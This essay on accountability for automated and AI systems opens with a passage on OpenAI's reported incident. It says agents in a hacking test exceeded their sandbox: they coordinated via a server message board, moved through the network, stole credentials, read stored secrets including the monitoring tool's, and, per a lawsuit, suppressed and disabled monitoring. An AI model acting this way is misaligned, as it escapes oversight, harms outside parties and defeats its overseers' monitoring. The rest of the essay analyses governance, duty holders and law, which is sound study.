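The team that saw the agents' activity around 26 May had received a warning and at least partly understood it. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whether the team told anyone, or whether it could have stopped the agents. If the team had no authority to stop them and no obvious person to tell, its knowledge was of little use.

The on-call staff in June knew more, because they had traced the alert to agents that were using the server as a message board and to move around the network. They still advised against stopping the run, and OpenAI does not give their reasons. They may have thought that a hacking test was bound to produce something that looked like hacking. The word "advised" also leaves it unclear who decided. Somebody with authority may have accepted the advice, or the run may have continued because nobody made a decision.

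In July the people in charge of detecting and responding to incidents had the authority to act, and they moved quickly on what they understood. They took the server offline, removed a shared password from new work and reported the flaw to the server's manufacturer. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI concedes that its existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent" to these leaders. They therefore repaired the server without dealing with the agents' tendency to look for a way out, and the agents soon found another way out.

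This resembles the hospital case, in which the clinical engineers know about the pumps but the security team controls the threshold. At OpenAI, the on-call staff knew the relevant fact in June, while the leaders had the authority in July. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July should have brought that knowledge and authority together, but OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what that person knew.

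The fourth warning led to a shutdown, but responders only began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alert came at 12:03. In that time, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets stored by OpenAI, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### A duty to pause within 30 minutes

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving AI to its existing incident plan. It will include a list of triggers that sets out which behaviour staff must escalate and how they must respond at each level of severity. Examples include agents trying to get past a security boundary and agents coordinating without permission, both of which staff had seen by the end of June. With such a list, an on-call engineer would not have to judge alone whether odd behaviour in a hacking test was odd enough to report.

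Another part specifies which teams must join a response. OpenAI also promises to clarify decision rights, including who may approve a restart, which would have mattered on 7 July, and who may pause an activity, isolate a system or notify affected outsiders.

The most concrete change is to how OpenAI handles urgent alerts from software that monitors the models' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software flagging something. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, and those people may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

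Under the new rule, a test would stop after an alert unless somebody could show that the alert was false. In June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The engineer would also no longer have to justify interrupting an expensive experiment on a suspicion. If OpenAI had applied a half-hour limit to the alert of 19 July, the tests would have stopped by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

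The rule will also interrupt harmless work. Suppose one urgent alert in 100 is real, and responders can dismiss 80 of the other 99 within half an hour. They would then pause 20 experiments, 19 of them needlessly. If those pauses delay a product, managers will be tempted to narrow the definition of an urgent alert, so somebody needs the authority to refuse that change.

The rule might not have stopped the test on 27 June. Responders had established that the agents were scanning the network, so strictly speaking the alert was not false. But people who considered scanning normal in a hacking test could still have dismissed it. The rule therefore works only if the triggers are specific enough to prevent this.

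OpenAI has made three teams jointly responsible for pausing, and does not say which one decides if they disagree. People in Cymek's experiments checked less when they shared a monitoring task, so three teams may each wait for another to act. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if the people it pages do not reply, but this would not resolve a disagreement between the teams.

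These measures work only if an alert arrives. The Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit refers to an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. An owner who relies on one monitoring tool could then take the absence of alerts as a sign that the system is working properly.

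### Was unclear ownership really the problem?

OpenAI blames unexpected coordination between agents, previously unknown flaws in the server software, and indirect routes to the internet, but does not name unclear ownership as a cause. Its remedies suggest that ownership was a factor. OpenAI writes that it wants to ensure "clear visibility and ownership" of such concerns, and a company has little reason to clarify decision rights that were already clear. This is only modest evidence, because after an embarrassing failure companies tend to fix everything that was criticised, whether or not it contributed.

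OpenAI puts more weight on the attack's novelty, describing it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. It argues that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Staff who expected human intruders may not have known how to interpret notes that agents left for one another.

A new kind of problem can end up without an owner, because an incident's category determines who deals with it. In another case, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI treated this as misalignment, meaning a model pursued something its makers did not intend, but handled the Hugging Face attack as a conventional security incident. In June, agents were both misbehaving and compromising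 a server, so safety staff and security staff could each have thought the problem was mainly the other's.

Weak monitoring is another plausible explanation, because a system's owner cannot act on a warning that never comes. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Staff also missed some early signs. An independent researcher later found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

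Better monitoring would have helped, but it is only part of the solution. OpenAI says its new software would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Yet staff received the June alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

OpenAI acknowledges that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That is a fair point about the 27 June alert, since a security team sees many alerts and this one looks more alarming now than it did then. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for July, when staff knew that something had taken control of a server and still restarted the tests within two days.

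A more damaging explanation is that people with authority were warned and chose speed. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Employees also said the company's president and chief information security officer made many day-to-day security decisions. OpenAI responded that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

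If that account is right, the employees knew whom to warn, and the executives could have slowed the tests but did not expect to be held accountable for refusing. In that case, clearer decision rights would not have changed the executives' minds. But the emails were about monitoring in general, so they do not show that any executive knew in June that agents were getting out. Haste among executives and unclear responsibilities below them could both have contributed.

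Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their AI systems escaped from tests and attacked outside computers. That makes an explanation specific to OpenAI's organisation less convincing, though the other companies may have had similar gaps in ownership. It is hard to tell whether they did without an account of who received which warnings at each company.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

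The state claims that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. The state also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a whole community.

Bonta's office also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The two sides seem to differ on how OpenAI discovered the breach. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's report describes an internal alert that led its staff to contact Hugging Face.

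California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, although the state may count violations differently. The orders could therefore matter more than the fines.

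OpenAI's spokesperson said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the claims. A trial could establish who let the test continue on 27 June and who approved the restart on 7 July, but the parties could settle, as Knight and the SEC did, before anyone has to testify.

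## Does naming one responsible person solve the problem?

If an organisation names an owner in advance, it does not need a trial to establish who was in charge. Britain has tried this on a large scale in military flying and in finance. Staff know whom to warn, and the owner has a reason to look at risks that fall between teams and knows they will be questioned after an accident. But an organisation can also name someone mainly to have a person to punish.

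### Three levels of duty holder

The Ministry of Defence introduced duty holders and a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, after Haddon-Cave's report on the Nimrod. Under the regulator's *RA 1020*, each duty holder is personally and legally accountable for risk to life in the flying they oversee. The senior duty holder is the head of the Royal Navy, the Army or the RAF. That officer appoints operating duty holders, who are two-star officers such as air vice-marshals, and delivery duty holders, who usually command an air station. Both must have experience of supervising flying and formally accept the responsibility.

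A duty holder must keep every risk to life tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would take effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A duty holder who cannot show this must stop routine flying, and the ordinary chain of command may not try to influence the decision. If a budget plan would make flying less safe, the duty holder can record an objection. Only a named senior person may overrule it, and even then nobody can oblige the duty holder to accept the risk. In wartime, a commander may order flying outside the duty holder's limits, but must then accept and justify the extra risk.

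George Baber was also a named owner, but he managed the Nimrod's support while other officers were in charge of flying it. Duty holders are in charge of the flying, and the organisations that supply their aircraft have to give them evidence that the aircraft are safe.

More serious risks need more senior owners. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210* uses a grid based on the worst credible outcome and how often it is likely to happen.

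| Likely frequency | Lesser injuries | Serious injury | One or two staff deaths | Three staff deaths, or one member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a year | Operating | Operating | Senior | Senior |
| At least once a year | Delivery | Operating | Operating | Senior |
| At least once in ten years | Delivery | Delivery | Operating | Operating |
| Less often | Delivery | Delivery | Delivery | Operating |

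The Nimrod project team graded an explosion as "improbable". On this grid, even an improbable accident that could kill a whole crew is the responsibility of an operating duty holder, two ranks above Baber. That officer might have believed the same optimistic estimate, but would at least have had to accept responsibility for the hazard by name.

The rules also cover two problems that unclear ownership makes worse. A new duty holder must review every existing risk instead of inheriting a predecessor's judgement. The operating duty holder must keep a combined view of the risks for each type of aircraft and across all types, so somebody is responsible for noticing when many small risks add up to a large one.

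The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026), which also covers dangerous activities on land and at sea, has a fourth level, the executive duty holder, above the other three. The ministry's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026) requires managers to pass up any risk they are not authorised to accept. If nobody below the defence secretary can make a risk tolerable, the risk goes to the defence secretary, and the activity should normally stop.

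### Did duty holders make the RAF safer?

Ten years after Haddon-Cave's report, the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator, held a conference to review progress. *Strengthening Air Safety*, its account of the conference, reports that military speakers credited duty holders and the Authority with increasing personal accountability and independent checks. The speakers also wanted better links between aircrew and engineers. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because the regulator was reporting on its own conference.

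A researcher who had worked as an RAF engineer at RAF Waddington, a front-line base, heard a more mixed account from people there. The researcher interviewed 30 of them in early 2011 and did 21 more interviews in 2016. Most thought the RAF was safer than before the report, but few thought it was as safe as it should be. In the earlier interviews, some said that fear of litigation had made the organisation averse to risk. By 2016 many denied this, though some suspected that managers now used the denial as an excuse for not looking too closely at safety concerns.

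The fear of litigation had some basis in the rules. *RA 1210* notes that only a court can finally decide whether a risk was as low as reasonably practicable, and only after an accident. It also says risk owners should consider how their decision would look at that point. A careful officer might respond by ordering more paperwork, and interviewees complained that audits left less time to find out what could go wrong.

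Waddington's station commander also lacked some of the authority the role requires. The commander was legally accountable for the station's flying risks but had little or no control over who filled key safety posts. Some of those posts were vacant, and others tended to go to people who could not deploy for medical or personal reasons.

The interviewees were volunteers at one base, and most were sergeants or above. The RAF also introduced a new regulator, training and reporting system at about the same time, so the interviews cannot show how much of the improvement was due to duty holders.

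### Senior managers in finance

In 2013, a parliamentary commission concluded that top British bankers had too often avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions. The Senior Managers regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms. Regulators must approve the people in the most senior jobs. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and larger firms keep a map showing how these fit together. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

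In 2023, for example, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. After the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018, many customers could not use theirs. The regulator found that he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready. The Nimrod project team made a similar mistake when it relied on BAE Systems.

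The government and regulators are now simplifying the regime, and HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out the plans. The law firm HFW's briefing, *Key update on SM&CR reforms*, reports that the government and regulators want to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability. The first changes, in the Financial Conduct Authority's policy statement *PS26/6* (2026), cover the statements and maps of responsibilities, among other things, but further cuts need legislation.

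According to Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SM&CR to streamline senior manager accountability*, firms consider the regime broadly effective but unnecessarily burdensome to run. Because firms bear that burden, their view that the regime works is some evidence in its favor. But it is still an opinion, and the regime covers so many firms that it is hard to find a comparable group outside it to test whether it prevents failures.

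### When the named person takes the blame

Madeleine Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for an accident a "moral crumple zone", because the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a crumple zone protects a car's passengers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening, cut back the emergency cooling, and received much of the blame.

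Naming an owner could settle in advance who takes the blame, even if that person has little control over the risk. The operator of the Uber test car, for example, was convicted although she could not change its one-second braking delay. In a 2026 survey by Splunk, which sells security software, 78% of chief information security officers (CISOs) worried about personal liability, up from 56% a year earlier, according to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine. About 96% were responsible for their organisation's AI governance. Like Marshall Erwin at Fastly, many of them may lack the final say over whether to fix a risk.

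The best-known case began in October 2023, when the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown. Hackers had broken into the company's Orion software, a breach that came to light in 2020. The SEC made sweeping allegations of fraud and poor controls (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025, *SolarWinds Dismissed*). The court rejected most of them, including the argument that rules on accounting controls extended to cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. The court let the SEC pursue claims about a "Security Statement" describing the company's practices, because Brown had allegedly promoted it.

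Brown had not drafted that statement, as Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out. The company had written it for customers, nearly a year before it sold shares to the public. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the whole case and gave up the right to bring it again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes this as an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. So no court decided whether Brown had done anything wrong, and other CISOs still don't know what they could be liable for.

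The SolarWinds case is weaker evidence for the crumple zone than many CISOs suggest. The claims that survived were about what Brown told other people, which he could control, not his failure to keep hackers out. But the case may still have harmed risk assessment. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared honest internal assessments would be used against the people who wrote them. A CISO who fears this has a reason not to write down a weakness, which would keep others from assessing it.

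### Will people still report mistakes?

The psychologist James Reason argued that safety depends on people reporting their own errors and near misses, which they are unlikely to do if they expect punishment. In what he called a "just culture", an organisation punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes. One of his tests is whether a colleague with similar training might have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual will probably not prevent a repeat. Dennis Thompson rejects "anyone would have done it" as an excuse, but Reason uses the idea to find out what needs fixing.

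Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, doubts that anyone can draw a fair line between honest mistakes and recklessness. The person who draws it has power over the person they judge and usually knows how badly things turned out. He would rather ask who was hurt, what they need, and whose job it is to provide it.

Fear of blame could cancel out the benefit of having an owner. Suppose that without an owner, hospital staff report 80 hazards a year and the hospital fixes half of them, or 40. With a named owner, it fixes 90% of reported hazards. If fear reduces reports to 60, the hospital still fixes more than before, 54. If reports fall below about 44, it fixes fewer than it did without an owner.

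RAF staff submitted over 1,000 error reports in the year after Haddon-Cave's report, compared with ten under the old system in 2008. The new reporting system and training probably explain much of this increase, but the increase shows that commanders can be personally accountable while reporting rises. One likely reason is that duty holders are senior officers, so a mechanic who admits a mistake is not the person accountable for the aircraft. Haddon-Cave had also recommended a just culture, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air Safety* has sections on managing one and on determining accountability.

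Trust was fragile. In the first interviews at Waddington, many people thought the RAF still looked for someone to blame, and by 2016 one high-profile incident had set progress back. Some also suspected colleagues of filing reports just to pass difficult problems to their managers. That can be a nuisance, but it is partly the reason to name an owner, who can't claim to be unaware of a problem after receiving a report about it.

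### What separates an owner from a scapegoat?

Giving people responsibility is not enough. In Liu and Wu's trial, for instance, telling physicians that they were fully accountable made almost no difference to their accuracy. An owner also needs the authority to stop the system, information about what it is doing, time to decide, and resources to reduce the risk, and must be appointed before anything goes wrong.

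Suppose the hospital makes its head of security the owner of the tool that disconnected the pump server. She has enough authority, because she can raise the threshold or turn off automatic disconnection. But she doesn't know which machines treat patients, so the hospital would also have to require its clinical engineers to tell her.

She also has no time to judge individual disconnections, because the tool acts within seconds and may do so while she is asleep. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for each one as if she had approved it. But it is fair to hold her responsible for the rule the tool follows, because she had weeks to consider the threshold before anyone switched the tool on.

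Resources are a bigger problem. The best protection might be a second pump server, but the clinical engineers would have to pay for it from their budget. *JSP 815 Element 5* requires the ministry to align a duty holder's accountability with control of money. It allows an exception where the organisation makes this impossible, as long as the duty holder has enough influence to get the risk reduced. At the hospital, the responsible person might have to settle for a right to object on record, with a named director answering for any refusal.

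Finally, the hospital has to appoint her before the tool goes live, because appointing her after the pumps fail would only give the hospital someone to blame. She must also be free to refuse a risk she considers too high.

A director in charge of both security and clinical engineering could pay for the second server, but would know less about either field. The armed forces handle this trade-off by having several levels of owner, each with direct access to the one above. The hospital could do the same. It expects a treatment machine to be wrongly disconnected slightly more often than once every seven years. If one in ten of these disconnections killed a patient, there would be a death about once every 70 years. On the military grid, with a patient counted as a member of the public, that risk is still too serious for the lowest level of owner, so the head of security would have to pass it to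 the director.

### Mapping who does what

*What's my role?*, by Ryan and colleagues at the University of York, replaces the single owner with a diagram of everyone who affects a system's safety and how each of them is responsible. Each link in the diagram has the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The link also shows whether the responsibility is a role, a cause, a legal duty or a moral one. An AI system's responsibility can only be a role or a cause.

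The method works as follows:

1. List the people, institutions and AI systems that will operate the system or help to develop it.
2. List their tasks, their legal duties and the things they produce or use, such as training data and warnings.
3. Draw the links to show who is responsible for each task, who uses the result, and who is subordinate to whom.
4. Check each task against a set of prompts. It might be missing, incomplete, late, incorrect or duplicated, or belong to the wrong actor or to one with too much to do.
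5. Work out how each problem could affect safety, add tasks that would prevent or reduce it, and assign them.

Ryan and colleagues tried this on a tool they were developing for doctors who treat type 2 diabetes. It predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. The doctor can ignore the prediction. The training data came from many clinics over several years and covered some groups of patients poorly, so the tool might work badly for those patients. The researchers therefore gave the AI developer the extra task of checking the data and compensating for gaps where possible. They also added a check of the outside software used to build the tool.

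Most of the remedies for a wrong prediction fell to the doctor, who was supposed to question the patient, study the tool's explanation and rely on clinical expertise. These duties could make consultations longer and leave the doctor with more risk than before. Learning this while the developer can still change the tool is useful, because otherwise the doctor could become a moral crumple zone without anyone planning it.

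The same prompts could have revealed several problems in the hospital.

| Task | Who does it | Prompt | Possible problem | Extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | Security team | Wrong actor | The team cannot judge the harm from a false alarm | Clinical engineers estimate the harm first |
| List exempt machines | Network team | Incomplete | Nobody mentions a new treatment machine | Clinical engineers report each one |
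| Announce software updates | Nobody | Missing | The tool mistakes an update for an intruder | Whoever installs an update warns the security team |
| Reconnect machines at night | Network team | Too much to do | One technician covers the whole hospital | The hospital puts a second person on call |

Any of these extra tasks might have prevented the disconnection or shortened it, and none requires one person to understand the whole system. The map also partly protects people who did their part properly, because it records in advance what that part was.

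Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to show that the method finds real safety problems and helps reduce them. Their other example, the Tempe crash, relied on the accident report, so they already knew what to look for. The method does not yet estimate how likely or severe each problem is. A map of a large system could also become the kind of unread document that Haddon-Cave called "paper safety".

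A complete map can also leave nobody able to accept the total risk. Even if five hospital teams each perform every task on their maps, somebody still has to decide whether their combined risk is tolerable. Listing "accept the total risk" as a task could expose that omission, because the "missing" prompt would show that the task had no actor. But adding a director's name to the map does not give the director the power to switch the systems off.

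The hospital would probably do best to use the map to find the tasks and give a director the authority to accept or refuse the remaining risk. The director could not order the vendor to retrain its model, but could stop using the tool until the vendor did. Someone would also have to update the map whenever a team changed a threshold or connected a new kind of machine, or the director would be accepting risk based on an outdated description of the system.

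## What do laws and standards require of those who use automated decisions?

A hospital that chooses to appoint an owner can later abolish the post to save money, unless a law makes the appointment compulsory. Legislators have also tried holding a whole company or its board responsible, and making somebody pay for harm. Many of these rules are new, and some of the most relevant do not yet apply as of December 2026.

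### The overseer under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as many of those used in policing, border control and hiring. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems. A deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think normal use could endanger people. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider (the company that supplied the system) and then the authorities.

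Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override any output and bring the system to a safe stop.

An overseer with these powers is not quite an owner. She can reject an output, but the Act does not entitle her to change a threshold or retrain a model. She also does not answer to the regulator, because the duties and fines fall on the organisation. That protects her from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it makes the Act weaker than Britain's Senior Managers regime, under which regulators can punish a named individual.

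The organisation as a whole has both the authority and the duty to answer, but the EU AI Act lets it organise its own oversight and so does not settle who inside it may order a suspension. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof that they have assigned an overseer. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not who may switch off a particular system outside working hours.

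None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as policing or hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
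| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A private company that buys a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without assigning an overseer. According to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the supplier could even keep selling the same model after the deadline if its design does not materially change. The amendments also softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

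The hospital's security tool may fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act covers "safety components" of critical infrastructure, but its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The 2026 amendments also make a system's safety function depend on the purpose its provider intended. The vendor meant the tool to stop intruders, not to protect patients, even though it can cut off infusion pumps.

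### Two people to confirm a face

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act's preamble, in an extract published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of them to be the system's operator and the verifiers to work for different organisations.

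In experiments, two people checking the same machine sometimes did no better than one, so the value of requiring two people to check "separately" depends heavily on how that word is interpreted. An organisation could hide the first person's answer from the second and record who gave each answer. It would still have to decide what happens when the two disagree, and who is accountable if both are wrong.

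Lawmakers may also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in those fields can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception could remove the second check where an error does most harm. The exception is presumably meant to save time, since a border officer with a long queue can't always find a colleague to do the second check.

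### Who answers for an autonomous weapon?

The AI Act does not cover military systems. The main American policy on them is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, and its latest public version seems to be *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year.

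Under the 2023 text, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development. Three officials, two of them from the first group, must also approve the weapons before the armed forces receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the expected targets requires fresh approval. A similar rule might have made Boeing reassess MCAS when it extended the software to low speeds.

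Some of the directive's provisions seem to address the Patriot accidents of 2003. Screens must clearly indicate which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. The officer who ordered launchers to ready lacked this information and did not realise that one would fire. But the directive does not require senior approval for weapons that defend bases against sudden attack under an operator's supervision, and Patriot would probably qualify for this exemption. The directive also does not apply to cyber weapons.

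The directive gives many people a duty of care but doesn't specify who is accountable if they all take care and the weapon still hits the wrong target. The research and engineering office, the testing office and the armed service concerned must also coordinate to identify when a new design or environment calls for more testing, so each could reasonably expect another to point out the need.

In a sentence about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, the June memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as placing accountability in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The sentence does not address mistaken attacks, and the memorandum creates no right that an injured person could enforce in court.

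It does require contracts to prevent any company from disabling or materially modifying an AI system that the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. This gives the government authority over a decision for which it is accountable, but could delay a repair if the supplier discovers a dangerous fault before the government understands it.

People may come to exercise less judgement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person who only monitors can veto an action, as Patriot crews could in automatic mode, but that power is of little use if there is no time to exercise it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and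 that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

Congress may want a rule that the Pentagon can't rewrite. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a committee's draft defence bill would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The bill would put that principle into law but wouldn't specify which commander is responsible.

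The limited evidence about what happens in practice is not reassuring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. This may be partly because some projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees the principles.

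### Voluntary standards and AI agents

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, comes closer to recommending ownership in the full sense. It calls for teams and individuals who are "empowered, responsible, and trained" to manage AI risks. Under the framework, an organisation should document their roles, have executives take responsibility for decisions about those risks, and assign responsibility for shutting down a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures would provide most of what was missing in the hospital. But the framework is voluntary, and an organisation can use its terms without giving anyone new powers.

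Guidance on AI agents has begun to address owners more directly. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to make people meaningfully accountable for agents by deciding in advance when an agent needs human approval. The framework is also voluntary, and it depends on someone predicting which actions will matter. *Agents of Chaos*, for example, describes an agent that disabled its own email setup, and its owner might never have thought to require approval for that.

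A Pentagon instruction on software, in effect since 8 September 2026, is narrower but binding within the department. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers and their teams remain fully accountable for code AI writes for them. They must treat that code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

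The advantage of this arrangement is that the people accountable for the code can refuse to use it, but they may receive more code than they can review. If a developer can carefully review 500 lines a day and an agent writes 5,000, either nine-tenths of the code waits or the review becomes a formality, and the developer is fully accountable in both cases. The instruction also names "developers and development teams" together, so a team would still have to decide which member takes responsibility for a change.

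### Moving responsibility from the driver to the company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to avoid the moral crumple zone. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. Responsibility passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer that vouched for the car. The regulator can fine this company, order it to correct a fault, or suspend its authorisation.

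The Act holds the company that can change the software responsible for how it drives, so it joins control and responsibility better than most of these laws. However, it largely leaves the company to decide who inside it has the authority to delay a release or recall a fleet. Uber had full control of its test cars in 2018, yet its self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager.

The person in the driving seat also has duties: to be fit to drive, and to take over if the car gives a proper warning, after which they are responsible again. Courts may have to decide whether someone who had been watching a film got enough notice. The Act would probably not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash, because she was supervising an experimental car that no regulator had authorised to drive itself. The protection is not yet available, as the government plans to bring the full scheme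 into force in the second half of 2027.

### What a board has to approve

The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity places duties on the management bodies of energy companies, transport operators, many hospitals and other important services. These bodies must approve the organisation's measures against cyber risks, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training so that they can judge those measures. National law must make it possible to hold them liable for breaches of the rules. Member states had until October 2024 to adopt the necessary laws, and many were late.

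A board can stop almost anything, so the people who are answerable again have the authority to act. But directors, like the hospital's chief executive, may never hear of a particular threshold, and NIS2 does not require them to appoint an owner for each automated rule.

The directive does, however, give the hospital's directors a reason to ask about the pumps. It treats any loss of a service's availability as an incident, whether or not an intruder caused it, and requires measures to limit the effect of incidents on the service's users. A security tool that interrupts treatment therefore creates a risk that the board is supposed to manage. Before approving the tool, a director who understood this could ask the clinical engineers to review it.

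### "The AI did it" is no longer a defence

Other laws deal with liability for harm and leave internal arrangements to the organisation. California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). It rules out, as a legal defence, the practice Nissenbaum criticised of blaming the computer. The law firm Baker Botts notes that some AI developers had tried this argument.

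The ban is narrow, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's share of the fault. If the hospital case happened in California, an injured patient would usually have to show that somebody failed to take ordinary care, which is the state's general negligence rule according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The vendor could then blame the hospital's threshold, and the hospital could blame the vendor's model. AB 316 prevents both from blaming the tool, but the patient still has to work out which of them was careless.

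The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes that burden for some victims. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable when a defective product injures someone. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale if it still controls the product, for example through updates.

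Injured people will also find it easier to prove a defect. If a court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and it fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one seems likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In the Horizon cases, by contrast, English courts presumed that the computer system was working properly.

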